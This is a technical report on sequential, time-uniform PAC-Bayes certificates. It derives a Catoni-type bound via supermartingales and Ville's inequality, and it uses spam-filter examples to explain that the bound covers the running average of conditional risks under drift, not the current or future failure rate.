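# What sequential PAC-Bayes certificates guarantee when deployment data drift

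## PAC-Bayes bounds for data that arrive one at a time

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a model's failure rate, based on a record of observed failures. The limit is correct with a probability the user sets beforehand, such as 95%. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and "Bayes" refers to the formula's two probability distributions over models, a prior and a posterior. John Shawe-Taylor, Robert Williamson and David McAllester laid the foundations in the late 1990s. Later researchers applied the bounds to support vector machines and, from 2017, to neural networks.

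Most PAC-Bayes theorems require the user to fix the sample size before looking at any data. But an e-mail provider that has deployed a spam filter receives messages one at a time, with users correcting the mistakes, and may want to update its reported failure rate at any point. Sequential PAC-Bayes bounds give the provider a certificate, meaning a computable upper bound on a failure rate that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The provider can recompute this certificate after every message without weakening the guarantee.

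The proofs also don't assume that tomorrow's messages resemble today's. Whether this protects a spam filter when spammers change their methods depends on which quantity the certificate bounds. The derivation shows which quantity that is.

### Loss, risk and the KL term

Let $\theta$ be a model and $\Theta$ the set of models under consideration, for example all settings of the filter's weights. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ scores model $\theta$ on observation $i$ with a number in $[0,1]$. In the examples, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If all observations come from one fixed distribution, the risk $R(\theta)$ is the expected loss of $\theta$ on a new draw from it. The risk is unknown because the distribution is unknown, but the provider can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the observations at hand.

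The empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk for a model fixed before anyone sees the data. If the provider instead tries $M$ filters on the same messages and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, part of that filter's good record is luck, and a bound has to account for it. Alquier (2021) shows in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* that, for a finite set of $M$ candidates, the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound for a single model becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$, which adds $\ln M$. This union-bound argument adds up the probabilities that the bound fails for each candidate, so it gives no useful bound for an infinite set, such as the possible weights of a neural network.

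PAC-Bayes theory extends the argument by working with distributions over models. The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over $\Theta$ that the user fixes before the data arrive. The posterior $\rho$ is another distribution over $\Theta$, which the user may choose freely after seeing the data. Despite the names, $\rho$ need not come from Bayes' rule. A randomised predictor draws a model from $\rho$ and uses it, and the bound concerns the average risk of such a predictor, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)$. The price of choosing $\rho$ after the fact is the KL term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence

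$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\ln\frac{\rho(\theta)}{\pi(\theta)}\right],$$

where $\rho(\theta)/\pi(\theta)$ is a ratio of probabilities or, for continuous sets, of densities. It is zero when $\rho=\pi$ and grows as $\rho$ moves its weight to places where $\pi$ put little. It is infinite if $\rho$ gives weight to models that $\pi$ ruled out. If $\pi$ spreads its weight evenly over $M$ models and $\rho$ puts everything on one of them, the KL term is exactly $\ln M$, the old union-bound price. A KL term of 5 therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 148 equally weighted candidates.

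### The guarantee for a sample of fixed size

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, proved a version for failure counts that Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, restate for any loss in $[0,1]$ and count among the two tightest for such losses. Fix the sample size $n$, the prior $\pi$, the error probability $\delta$ and a tuning number $s>0$. Let $L$ be the average, over models drawn from $\rho$, of the total loss on the $n$ observations, which for failures is simply the $\rho$-average count of failures. For independent observations from one distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors $\rho$ at once,

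$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{sL+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-s}} .$$

Everything on the right is computable. For rare failures the exponent is small and the bound is close to $(sL+\mathrm{KL}+\ln(1/\delta))/(n(1-e^{-s}))$. This is roughly the observed failures plus a term for selection and a term for confidence, divided by the sample size and then increased slightly. The number $s$ sets the relative weights of these terms.

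Catoni's setting was already more general than this textbook statement. In his book, he assumes that the observations are independent but allows each to have its own distribution, and he defines a model's risk as its probability of error averaged over the $n$ observations. The sequential literature therefore did not introduce the idea of averaging risks over time.

The bound holds for all $\rho$ together, so the posterior may depend on the data, but the sample size $n$ may not. A provider who recomputes the formula every evening and publishes it the first time it drops below a target has let $n$ depend on the data. Each evening is another chance for the formula to be wrong, and the stopping rule favours evenings when luck made the filter look good. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, stress that bounds for a fixed sample size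 are invalid when the size depends on the data. The provider needs a time-uniform bound, which is valid at all times at once.

### Histories, gamblers and Ville's inequality

For data that arrive in sequence, the notion of risk has to follow along. The history $\mathcal{H}_{i-1}$ is everything observed before step $i$ (formally, the history is a filtration, a growing collection of the events that the observer can already decide). The conditional risk of model $\theta$ at step $i$ is its expected loss given that history,

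$$\mu_i(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_i(\theta)\mid\mathcal{H}_{i-1}\right].$$

For the spam filter, this is the probability that it misjudges the next message, considering all the mail that has come in so far. The conditional risk may differ from step to step and may depend on the past in any way. The running average risk up to step $t$ is the mean of the conditional risks,

$$\bar R_t(\theta)=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mu_i(\theta),\qquad \bar R_t(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\bar R_t(\theta),$$

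and the current risk is the conditional risk at the present step alone. For independent observations from one distribution, all of these coincide with $R(\theta)$.

The mathematical tool for such sequences comes from gambling. Picture a gambler who starts with one coin, never borrows, and knows the whole history before each round. In every round the expected return on the stake, given the history, is at most the stake itself. The game is fair or tilted toward the house. The gambler's wealth $M_t$ is then a non-negative supermartingale: a random process whose expected next value, given the history, is never above its present value,

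$$\mathbb{E}[M_t\mid\mathcal{H}_{t-1}]\le M_{t-1}.$$

If equality holds throughout, the process is a martingale.

How rich can the gambler get? At any single round the expected wealth is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance of holding 20 coins or more at that round is at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same limit for the entire game:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(M_t\ge \tfrac1\delta\ \text{for some } t\right)\le\delta .$$

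*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives a short proof in which the gambler stops when wealth reaches 20 coins, or at round $N$ if that comes earlier. No stopping rule of this type can make a fair or unfavourable game favourable, so the expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1. In every run that reaches the target by round $N$, the wealth on stopping is at least 20. Those runs can therefore have a total probability of at most 1/20, or else they alone would push the expectation above 1. Since $N$ was arbitrary, the same limit applies to unlimited play, and the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 coins is at most 5%, even if it is checked after every round.

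### A bound for losses between 0 and 1

The sequential counterpart of Catoni's bound follows from a suitable choice of game. Fix $s>0$. The curve $e^{-sx}$ is convex, so between $x=0$ and $x=1$ it lies on or below the straight line through its end points:

$$e^{-sx}\le 1-(1-e^{-s})\,x .$$

Put the loss in place of $x$ and take the expectation given the history. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-s\ell_i(\theta)}\mid\mathcal{H}_{i-1}\right]\le 1-(1-e^{-s})\,\mu_i(\theta).$$

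Now multiply up the ratios of the two sides over the steps:

$$M_t(\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{e^{-s\ell_i(\theta)}}{1-(1-e^{-s})\,\mu_i(\theta)},\qquad M_0(\theta)=1 .$$

The denominators are never below $e^{-s}$, so the process is well defined and positive. Given the history before step $t$, the product up to step $t-1$ and $\mu_t(\theta)$ are known, and only the factor $e^{-s\ell_t(\theta)}$ is random. By the inequality above, the expectation of this factor is at most the denominator. The expected value of $M_t(\theta)$ given the history is therefore at most $M_{t-1}(\theta)$, so the process is a supermartingale. For losses that are exactly 0 or 1, the straight line touches the curve at both possible values, so this expected value equals $M_{t-1}(\theta)$.

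$M_t(\theta)$ is the wealth of a gambler who bets on success in every round, at odds that are fair under the true conditional risk. With $s=1$ and a conditional risk of 0.2%, each success raises the wealth by about 0.13% and each failure reduces it by about 63%. Nobody can compute this wealth in practice, since the conditional risks are unknown, but the proof needs only that the process exists and that Ville's inequality applies to it. If the filter fails much less often than its true risks imply, the wealth becomes very large, which is improbable by Ville's inequality.

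To cover many models at once, let the gambler split the initial coin among them in the proportions given by $\pi$ and play each game separately with its share. The total wealth $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}M_t(\theta)$ is again a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1. This is the point at which the prior must not depend on the data: a split that used knowledge of later rounds would not be a fair start. By Ville's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

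$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}M_t(\theta)<\frac1\delta\quad\text{for all } t .$$

This controls an average under $\pi$, and the posterior is what matters in use. The bridge is the change-of-measure inequality of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function $h$ of the model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[h(\theta)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\left[e^{h(\theta)}\right].$$

To prove the inequality, subtract the KL term from the left side, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\ln\left(e^{h(\theta)}\pi(\theta)/\rho(\theta)\right)$. The logarithm is concave, so moving the expectation inside it can only raise the value, and the expectation of $e^{h(\theta)}\pi(\theta)/\rho(\theta)$ under $\rho$ is at most that of $e^{h(\theta)}$ under $\pi$. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011), in *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales*, point out that this relation is deterministic.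 Applying a probabilistic inequality once, to the average of $e^{h(\theta)}$ under $\pi$, therefore gives a bound that holds for every $\rho$ simultaneously, including one chosen using the data.

Take $h(\theta)=\ln M_t(\theta)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the change of measure together with Ville's inequality gives, for all $t$ and all $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t}-\ln\left(1-(1-e^{-s})\mu_i(\theta)\right)\right]\le sL_t+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta ,$$

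where $L_t$ is the $\rho$-average count of failures up to step $t$. The left side still holds the conditional risks inside logarithms. The function $-\ln(1-(1-e^{-s})x)$ is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Apply it once to the average over the $t$ steps and once to the average over $\rho$. The left side is then at least $-t\ln\left(1-(1-e^{-s})\bar R_t(\rho)\right)$, and solving for the running average risk gives the reference bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $t\ge1$ and all posteriors $\rho$ at once,

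$$\bar R_t(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1-\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{sL_t+\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}\right)}{1-e^{-s}} .$$

The right side is Catoni's expression with $t$ in place of $n$. The bound holds at all times without being any looser, and at $t=n$ it has the same value as Catoni's. On the left, the running average risk replaces the fixed risk $R$. Jensen's inequality loosens the bound only slightly when failures are rare, because the convex function is then almost linear. Even if the conditional risk jumps from 0 to 20% halfway through, the two uses of Jensen's inequality change the exponent by only about 3% at $s=1$.

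The derivation fits the general scheme of Chugg and colleagues. Their main theorem starts from a process $P_t(\theta)$ for each model that never exceeds some $U_t(\theta)$, where $\exp U_t(\theta)$ is a supermartingale with an expected starting value of at most 1. It concludes that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}P_t(\theta)\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)$$

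for all times and all posteriors together. The proof is the same chain of mixture, change of measure and Ville. A new bound therefore only needs a new supermartingale, and here $P_t(\theta)=U_t(\theta)=\ln M_t(\theta)$.

A search found no published martingale version of Catoni's inequality in this form, so the report gives the full derivation. The survey *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) lists general-purpose martingale bounds of several other types, including Hoeffding-Azuma, Bernstein and kl. Chugg and colleagues recover Catoni's theorem in time-uniform form, but their method needs exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, and loses a small factor. The closest result is another one in the same paper, which bounds the empirical risk in terms of an exponential moment of the loss. Applying it to the success score $1-\ell_i(\theta)$ instead of the loss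 reverses its direction, so that it bounds the true risk from the observed risk. The straight-line inequality and one use of Jensen's inequality then give the reference bound, which is best regarded as a short corollary of published work.

### Where independence would have entered

The sequential proof does not require the observations to be independent. The standard proof for a fixed sample splits the expectation of a product of $n$ factors into a product of $n$ expectations, which independence justifies. The sequential proof instead removes one factor at a time, starting with the latest, and takes its expectation given the history. Any dependence of the present message on earlier ones is already included in $\mu_i(\theta)$. The proof therefore still holds if spammers study the filter's past decisions or the mix of languages changes overnight.

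The theorem still requires losses in $[0,1]$. The user must choose $\pi$, $s$ and $\delta$ before the data arrive, and must fix the rule that scores step $i$ before observation $i$ arrives. Every model to which $\rho$ gives weight needs a score on every observation, since $L_t$ averages over all of them. Chugg and colleagues caution that dropping assumptions about the data shifts the burden to the losses, and that for badly behaved losses the bounds may be true but meaningless. This is not a concern here, because losses in $[0,1]$ always have finite conditional expectations. When the risk changes over time, the left-hand side of the bound is the model's risk at each step, averaged over the steps.

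### What the bound gives in numbers

Suppose the provider has logged 10,000 messages and 10 failures, an observed failure rate of 0.1%, and wants 95% confidence, so $\delta=0.05$ and $\ln(1/\delta)\approx3.0$. With $s=1$ and a single filter that the provider fixed in advance, the KL term is zero. The exponent is $(10+3.0)/10{,}000\approx0.0013$, and dividing by $1-e^{-1}\approx0.632$ gives a certificate of about 0.21%. If the provider instead chose the filter after seeing the data, with a KL term of 5 and the same $L_t=10$, the exponent rises to 0.0018 and the certificate to about 0.28%.

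If the conditional risk of the fixed filter had been 0.3% at every step, a gambler betting on success with $s=1$ in a fair game would have turned one coin into about 8,000 over these 10,000 rounds. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever holding that much is at most 1 in 8,000. If the risk had been 0.21% at every step, the gambler would have ended with a little over 20 coins, which is about the threshold $1/\delta=20$ for $\delta=0.05$.

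For comparison, Chugg and colleagues derive a time-uniform bound of Hoeffding type, which for losses in $[0,1]$ reads

$$\bar R_t(\rho)\le\frac{L_t}{t}+\frac{s}{8}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{s\,t}.$$

It uses the same argument with a different supermartingale. For 10,000 observations and a KL term of 5, its best value of $s$ is about 0.08. The table tracks one hypothetical log over time. The reference bound uses $s=1$ throughout.

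| Observations | Failures | Reference bound, one model fixed in advance | Reference bound, KL term of 5 | Hoeffding-type bound, KL term of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.7% | 12.2% | above 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63% | 1.4% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.21% | 0.28% | 2.1% |

With 95% probability, the three figures in each column are all valid at once, along with every figure that could be computed between them. After 10,000 observations, the Hoeffding-type bound is more than seven times as large as the reference bound. Its term $s/8$ allows for the greatest variance a loss in $[0,1]$ can have, which is 1/4 and occurs when a model fails half the time. A model that fails once in a thousand times has a variance of about 0.001. Catoni's form accounts for this smaller variance, and for a system that rarely fails, the difference determines whether the certificate is useful.

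A cruder way to get a bound that is valid at all times is to apply the fixed-sample bound at every $t$ and split $\delta$ among the steps, for example with a share of $\delta/(t(t+1))$ at step $t$. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues observe that any PAC-Bayes bound can be extended this way and describe the resulting loosening as small for bounds of this type, whereas Chugg and colleagues call the naive version too loose. In the example, the split adds about 18 to the numerator of the exponent and raises the certificate from 0.28% to 0.58%. That is small compared with the Hoeffding-type figure, but twice the figure from Ville's inequality. This method also works only for data to which the fixed-sample bound applies.

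The main weakness of the reference bound is that it depends on the tuning number $s$, and no single value suits all times. The choice $s=1$ happens to be nearly optimal for 10 failures and a KL term of 5. On the same data, $s=0.1$ would give a bound of 0.94%, and $s=3$ about 0.40%. But if the observed failure rate stays at 0.1% for a million messages, $s=1$ gives 0.159% and will never go below 0.158% however long the log becomes, while $s=0.1$ gives 0.113%.

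A user who cannot guess the right $s$ may try several values and divide $\delta$ among them. Ten values add $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the numerator, which in the example raises the certificate from 0.28% to 0.32% if $s=1$ is among them. For independent data and a fixed sample size, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove that adding at most $\ln(2+\sqrt{2n})$ to the numerator, about 5 at $n=10{,}000$, makes the bound hold for every positive $s$ at once, so the user can choose $s$ after seeing the data. On the 10,000 messages, that would give about 0.36%.

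## What is bounded: an average of past conditional risks

The reference bound limits the running average risk, the mean of the conditional risks at all steps so far. If a provider publishes "95% certain that the failure rate is below 0.21%", readers may mistake the figure for a permanent property of the filter, its failure rate today or next month, or the share of messages it has misjudged. These misreadings do little harm while the risk stays constant, but once it changes, the quantities readers have in mind can differ from the running average by a factor of ten or more.

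The examples below use one filter that the provider fixed in advance, so the KL term is zero, with $s=1$ and $\delta=0.05$.

### Five quantities and when they agree

The running average risk $\bar R_t(\theta)$ has a concrete reading. Pick one of the past steps at random, restore the history before it, and draw that step's observation afresh. The probability that the filter fails on the fresh draw is $\bar R_t(\theta)$. Four other quantities are easy to confuse with it:

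- The risk under a fixed distribution, $R(\theta)$, exists only if all messages come from one unchanging source.
- The current risk, $\mu_t(\theta)$, is the last of the $t$ terms in the running average.
- The risk at a future step, $\mu_{t+k}(\theta)$, depends on what happens between now and then, so it is usually still random today.
- The observed failure frequency, $L_t/t$, is the share of failures in the log, luck included.

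If the conditional risk is the same number $r$ at every step, past and future, then the running average, the current risk, the future risk and $R(\theta)$ all equal $r$. For losses of 0 or 1 this is a strict condition, because it makes failures independent, with probability $r$ at every step. The messages may still change in language or sender, as long as the filter's chance of misjudging the next one stays the same.

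Some sequential methods assume a version of this condition from the start. In *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021) test hypotheses about an unending stream of observations that all have the same mean, so each new observation adds information about that single number. They mention drug and vaccine surveillance as an application.

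The observed frequency differs from the other four even when the risk is constant. A filter with a risk of 0.1% makes 10 mistakes in 10,000 messages on average, but 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, make the same distinction when they ask how much of one forecaster's lead over another is luck. Their target is the average of the expected score differences at each past step, given what had happened before. Nobody ever observes this target, because the true probabilities of the outcomes stay hidden. The statistician sees only the average of the actual score differences, and the gap between the two, multiplied by $t$, is a martingale. For the spam filter the corresponding process is

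$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\ell_i(\theta)-\mu_i(\theta)\right),$$

whose expected change at each step is zero. A certificate allows for how far this sum can plausibly have fallen below zero through good luck.

The conditional risk can change even when the population is fixed. Mineiro (2022), in *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean*, gives the example of sampling without replacement, where the quantity of interest is fixed but the distribution of the next draw keeps changing. Suppose an auditor samples this way from an archive of 1,000 messages, 10 of which are failures. If the first 500 draws include only 2 failures, 8 remain among the other 500 messages, so the next draw has a risk of 1.6%, although the archive's failure rate is still 1%.

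### A jump from 0.1% to 5%

The following calculation applies the reference bound to a hypothetical service. The service runs for 10,000 steps at a risk of 0.1%. Then spammers find a new method, and the risk jumps to 5% and stays there. To keep the arithmetic simple, the number of failures is set to its expected value throughout. After $n$ bad steps the running average risk is

$$\bar R=\frac{10{,}000\times 0.001+0.05\,n}{10{,}000+n}.$$

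After 200 bad steps, the running average is $(10+10)/10{,}200$, or about 0.20%. The exponent in the reference bound is $(20+3.0)/10{,}200\approx0.00225$, which gives a certificate of about 0.36%. The certificate correctly bounds the running average, but the current risk is 5%, about 14 times the certified figure.

| Bad steps since the jump | Failures so far | Running average risk | Certificate | Current risk |
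|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.20% | 0.36% | 5% |
| 1,150 | 67 | 0.61% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,250 | 122 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 510 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5% |

If the provider has promised to act when the certificate exceeds 1%, about 1,150 bad steps and 57 failures will occur first. The running average reaches 1% after 2,250 bad steps and never reaches 5%, because it always includes the 10,000 good steps. The certificate passes 5% after about 17,000 bad steps, but only because $s=1$ makes the formula loose at high failure rates. Methods that give recent failures more weight detect the same jump much sooner.

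A longer good record makes the certificate tighter while conditions are stable but slower to respond to a change. With 1,000 good steps before the jump, the certificate passes 1% after about 54 bad steps. With 100,000 good steps, it takes about 12,200.

These figures are consistent with the theorem. Multiplying the certificate by the number of steps gives an upper bound on the sum of the conditional risks. After 200 bad steps this bound is $0.0036\times10{,}200$, or about 36, while the true sum is 20. A sum of up to 36 allows 36 steps at which the filter was certain to fail, so the certificate does not limit the risk at any single step.

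A provider who reads the certificate as the current failure rate can also overestimate that rate. Suppose a service's risk is 5% for the first 1,000 steps and then falls to 0.1%. After 10,000 more steps, the running average is about 0.55% and the certificate is about 0.90%, which is nine times the current risk.

Treating the certificate as a forecast is a larger mistake. A forecast of 0.36% would lead the provider to expect fewer than 4 failures in the next 1,000 messages. If the risk stays at 5% after the 200 bad steps, there will be about 50, and if the spammers give up, there may be only one. The log doesn't determine which will happen, and no method can bound future risk without assumptions about how the data may change.

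### A target that moves and is itself random

The certificate bounds a running average that can change over time, whereas a classical confidence interval narrows around a fixed number. Suppose the filter's risk is 0.1% on weekdays and 0.8% at weekends, with equal mail volume every day and a log that starts on a Monday. The running average is 0.10% on the first Friday evening, 0.30% on Sunday evening and 0.22% on the following Friday. By the Friday of the tenth week it is 0.29%, so the weekly swings shrink but do not vanish. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) observe in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that many online experiments run for at least a week because of such swings. A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals that are all valid at once, and the certificate is its one-sided counterpart.

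*Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulation with a moving target of this type. The conditional mean of the data swings up and down, and a 90% confidence sequence follows its running average, which the paper calls the "average conditional mean thus far". If the observations are independent and the mean and variance never change, the same intervals cover the fixed mean.

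The target is also random, because each conditional risk depends on the history, which is itself random. Howard and colleagues allow for this in their general set-up, though none of their applications needs it. Suppose the filter has a risk of 0.1% until its first failure, after which other spammers copy the successful message and the risk rises to 5%. If the first failure comes at message 100, the running average after 3,000 messages is about 4.8%. If it comes at message 2,000, the average is about 1.7%. In about one run in twenty there is no failure, and the average is 0.1%.

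In such a run the certificate is 0.16%, which is correct. Yet if the same service were restarted many times, its risk over the first 3,000 messages would average about 3.4%. The certificate bounds the risk only along the path that the service actually took. Choe and Ramdas deliberately take this view and call it prequential, a term from the statistician Philip Dawid. They judge forecasters by the forecasts they made and the outcomes that occurred, not by the forecasts they would have made had events gone differently.

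### What counts as known

Conditional risks depend on what the history contains. Suppose the provider scores one message at a time, drawn at random from a very large archive of typical weeks, with the same weekday and weekend risks as before. If the history includes the day on which the sender wrote the message, the conditional risk is 0.1% for a weekday message and 0.8% for a weekend one. If the provider leaves out the day, the conditional risk is the mixture

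$$\tfrac57\times0.1\%+\tfrac27\times0.8\%=0.3\%$$

at every step. The messages, the filter and the failures are identical in both cases. Without the day, the risk appears constant. With the day, it changes from step to step, and the current risk for a Sunday message is more than twice as high.

The certificate is the same number for either history because its formula uses only the logged failures. It bounds each running average with probability at least 95%, because the derivation works for any history that contains the past losses and lets the user fix the scoring rule for a step before its outcome arrives. The general theorem of Chugg and colleagues also allows the history to include more than the data. After 10,000 draws, the two running averages usually differ by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, so the choice of history matters much more for the current risk than for the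 long-run average.

In the drift example, when the conditional risk rises depends on the history it is conditioned on. For an insider who sees the spammers switch methods, the risk jumps to 5% at once. For an observer who has only the log of failures and treats the date of the switch as random, it lies between 0.1% and 5% and climbs as failures accumulate. Both are legitimate conditional risks for the same messages.

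In the extreme case, the history contains everything that determines the next outcome. Choe and Ramdas distinguish the "observable" history of the forecasters and the statistician from an "oracle" history, which also includes the hidden probability of each outcome. They define their target relative to the oracle history and allow the hidden probability to be 1 for the outcome that occurs. Every conditional risk is then 0 or 1, and the running average risk equals the observed failure frequency. The certificate is still correct, since the formula always gives a value above the observed frequency, but the provider learns nothing from it that isn't already in the log. A certificate can therefore separate luck from risk only when risk is defined relative to a history that leaves some uncertainty about the next outcome.

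The choice of history also matters when a provider combines several sources of evidence. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) studies betting processes like the gambler's wealth in the derivation of the reference bound. One of them tests whether a series of zeros and ones comes from independent draws with a common distribution. The game is fair for an observer who sees only a score for each observation, which measures how far it deviates from the earlier ones. Choe and Ramdas simulated 10,000 runs of independent draws with a 30% chance of a one, so the hypothesis was true, and stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row. This stopping rule needs the raw data, which the scores do not reveal. The average wealth on stopping was 1.39, although a fair game that starts with one coin allows an average of at most 1.

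An observer with extra information can therefore raise the expected wealth by choosing when to stop. The certificate still holds, because Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$, whenever the observer stops. However, the extra information invalidates the common practice of merging evidence by averaging two wealth processes and treating the result as the wealth in a single fair game. If the two processes rest on different histories, the average may not be a fair game under either. The paper describes a correction that restores validity with a logarithmic penalty.

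### Looking often is safe, looking ahead is not

The provider may check a time-uniform certificate as often as it likes, and each value bounds the running average at the step when it is computed. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show the effect of repeated checking on an ordinary confidence interval by simulating an experiment hundreds of times with an allowed error rate of 10%. The chance that the interval has missed the true value at least once starts at 10% and grows quickly as the experiment continues, while the same chance for a confidence sequence stays below 10%.

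The guarantee also holds for times chosen in hindsight. Howard and colleagues prove that a confidence sequence is valid at all times simultaneously if and only if it is valid at every random time, including times that can be identified only afterwards. If an inspector searches last year's log and quotes the certificate from the evening when it looked best, the chance that it was wrong about the running average on that evening is still at most 5%.

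Suppose the provider tests a new filter and releases it as soon as the certificate drops to 1%. If no failure occurs, this happens at message 473. The provider may stop there without weakening the guarantee, but the 1% figure is valid only for the 473 test messages and does not cover message 474. Mineiro mentions a related use, gated deployment, in which a change to a live system must first be certified as an improvement with high probability. An operator who does this also assumes that conditions after the release will resemble those during the test.

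The time-uniform guarantee also does not ensure that an old certificate still bounds the current running average. If the risk is constant, the provider may keep the lowest certificate so far, because all of them bound the same number. Once the risk changes, the certificates bound different averages. In the drift example, the lowest certificate is 0.21%, at step 10,000, and the running average exceeds it after about 220 bad steps. Later certificates remain correct, but the one from step 10,000 no longer bounds the running average.

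### The case for an average over the past

The running average risk, multiplied by the number of steps, is the expected harm the system has caused so far, which regulators and operators have good reason to want to know. It is the sum of the risks to which the filter exposed its users, each calculated given what was known at the time. The observed failure count is a different quantity, because a dangerous system can avoid failures by luck. A log of 1,000 messages without a failure has an observed frequency of zero, but its certificate is 0.47%, so the data are still compatible with several expected failures.

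Statisticians choose such targets on purpose. Howard and colleagues consider a randomised experiment in which participants arrive one at a time. Each participant has two fixed potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the experimenter observes only one. Only the coin flip that assigns the treatment is random. The target is the average treatment effect over the participants so far, so it changes whenever someone new arrives. With this target, the researchers don't need to assume that early participants resemble later ones or that anyone sampled them from a larger population, but the result applies only to the people who took part.

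Choe and Ramdas also favour averaging because it shows which forecaster has done better overall. Henzi and Ziegel (2022) instead test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other at every step. Rejecting it shows only that the other forecaster was better at some point, which is rarely surprising. Choe and Ramdas used their method to compare FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game onward, their 95% confidence sequence favoured the betting odds on average. This conclusion did not require a model of baseball or an assumption that teams or forecasting methods stayed the same over the decade.

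For the spam filter, weighting all steps equally is reasonable when the provider reports total harm over a year, since a missed message in January counts as much as one in December. It is a poor choice when the provider must decide whether to switch the filter off tonight, because 10,000 old successes outweigh the 200 steps that matter most.

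## Which bounds stay valid when the risk changes over time

The reference bound limits the running average risk whether or not the conditional risk changes. Some other sequential PAC-Bayes bounds hold only if the conditional risk stays constant, and some that remain valid under drift limit a different average. A provider who takes a formula from the literature therefore has to check both the theorem's condition on the data and the quantity it bounds.

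### Bounds for martingales at a fixed sample size

Seldin and colleagues give five PAC-Bayes theorems for dependent data, numbered 4 to 8 in their paper. All five fix the sample size $n$ in advance. Theorem 4 compares the observed failure frequency with the true risk through the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, written in lower case to distinguish it from the KL term. For two probabilities $q$ and $p$,

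$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

It is zero when $q=p$ and grows as $p$ moves away from $q$. The theorem requires each model to have the same conditional risk $R(\theta)$ at every step. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all posteriors $\rho$ at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\!\left(\frac{L_n}{n}\,\Big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}R(\theta)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}.$$

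The certificate is the largest risk that satisfies this inequality. For 10,000 messages, 10 failures, a KL term of 5 and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.41%, compared with 0.28% for the reference bound.

The proof by Seldin and colleagues requires constant risk only in its second step. The first step replaces the dependent losses with independent coin flips that have the same means, which cannot lower the expected value of a convex function. These means may differ over time. The second step applies a known result for $n$ flips of the same coin, which gives the factor $n+1$.

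The kl form itself does not need a constant risk, however. For any $s>0$, the reference bound rearranges to

$$-s\,\frac{L_t}{t}-\ln\!\left(1-(1-e^{-s})\bar R_t(\rho)\right)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

If the running average risk exceeds the observed frequency, the maximum of the left side over all $s$ is $\mathrm{kl}(L_t/t\,\|\,\bar R_t(\rho))$. A provider who divides $\delta$ among several values of $s$ therefore gets close to a kl bound on the running average, even under drift. In the example, ten values that include $s=1$ give a bound of 0.32%. Theorem 4 gives 0.41%, which is larger, so on this log 0.41% would also have been a correct bound on the running average, although Theorem 4 does not prove it.

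Theorems 5 and 6 need no constant risk. They concern the differences between the conditional risks and the actual losses, whose expected value given the history is zero by definition. For losses in $[0,1]$, Theorem 5 reads

$$\left|\bar R_n(\rho)-\frac{L_n}{n}\right|\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2/\delta)}{s\,n}+\frac s8 .$$

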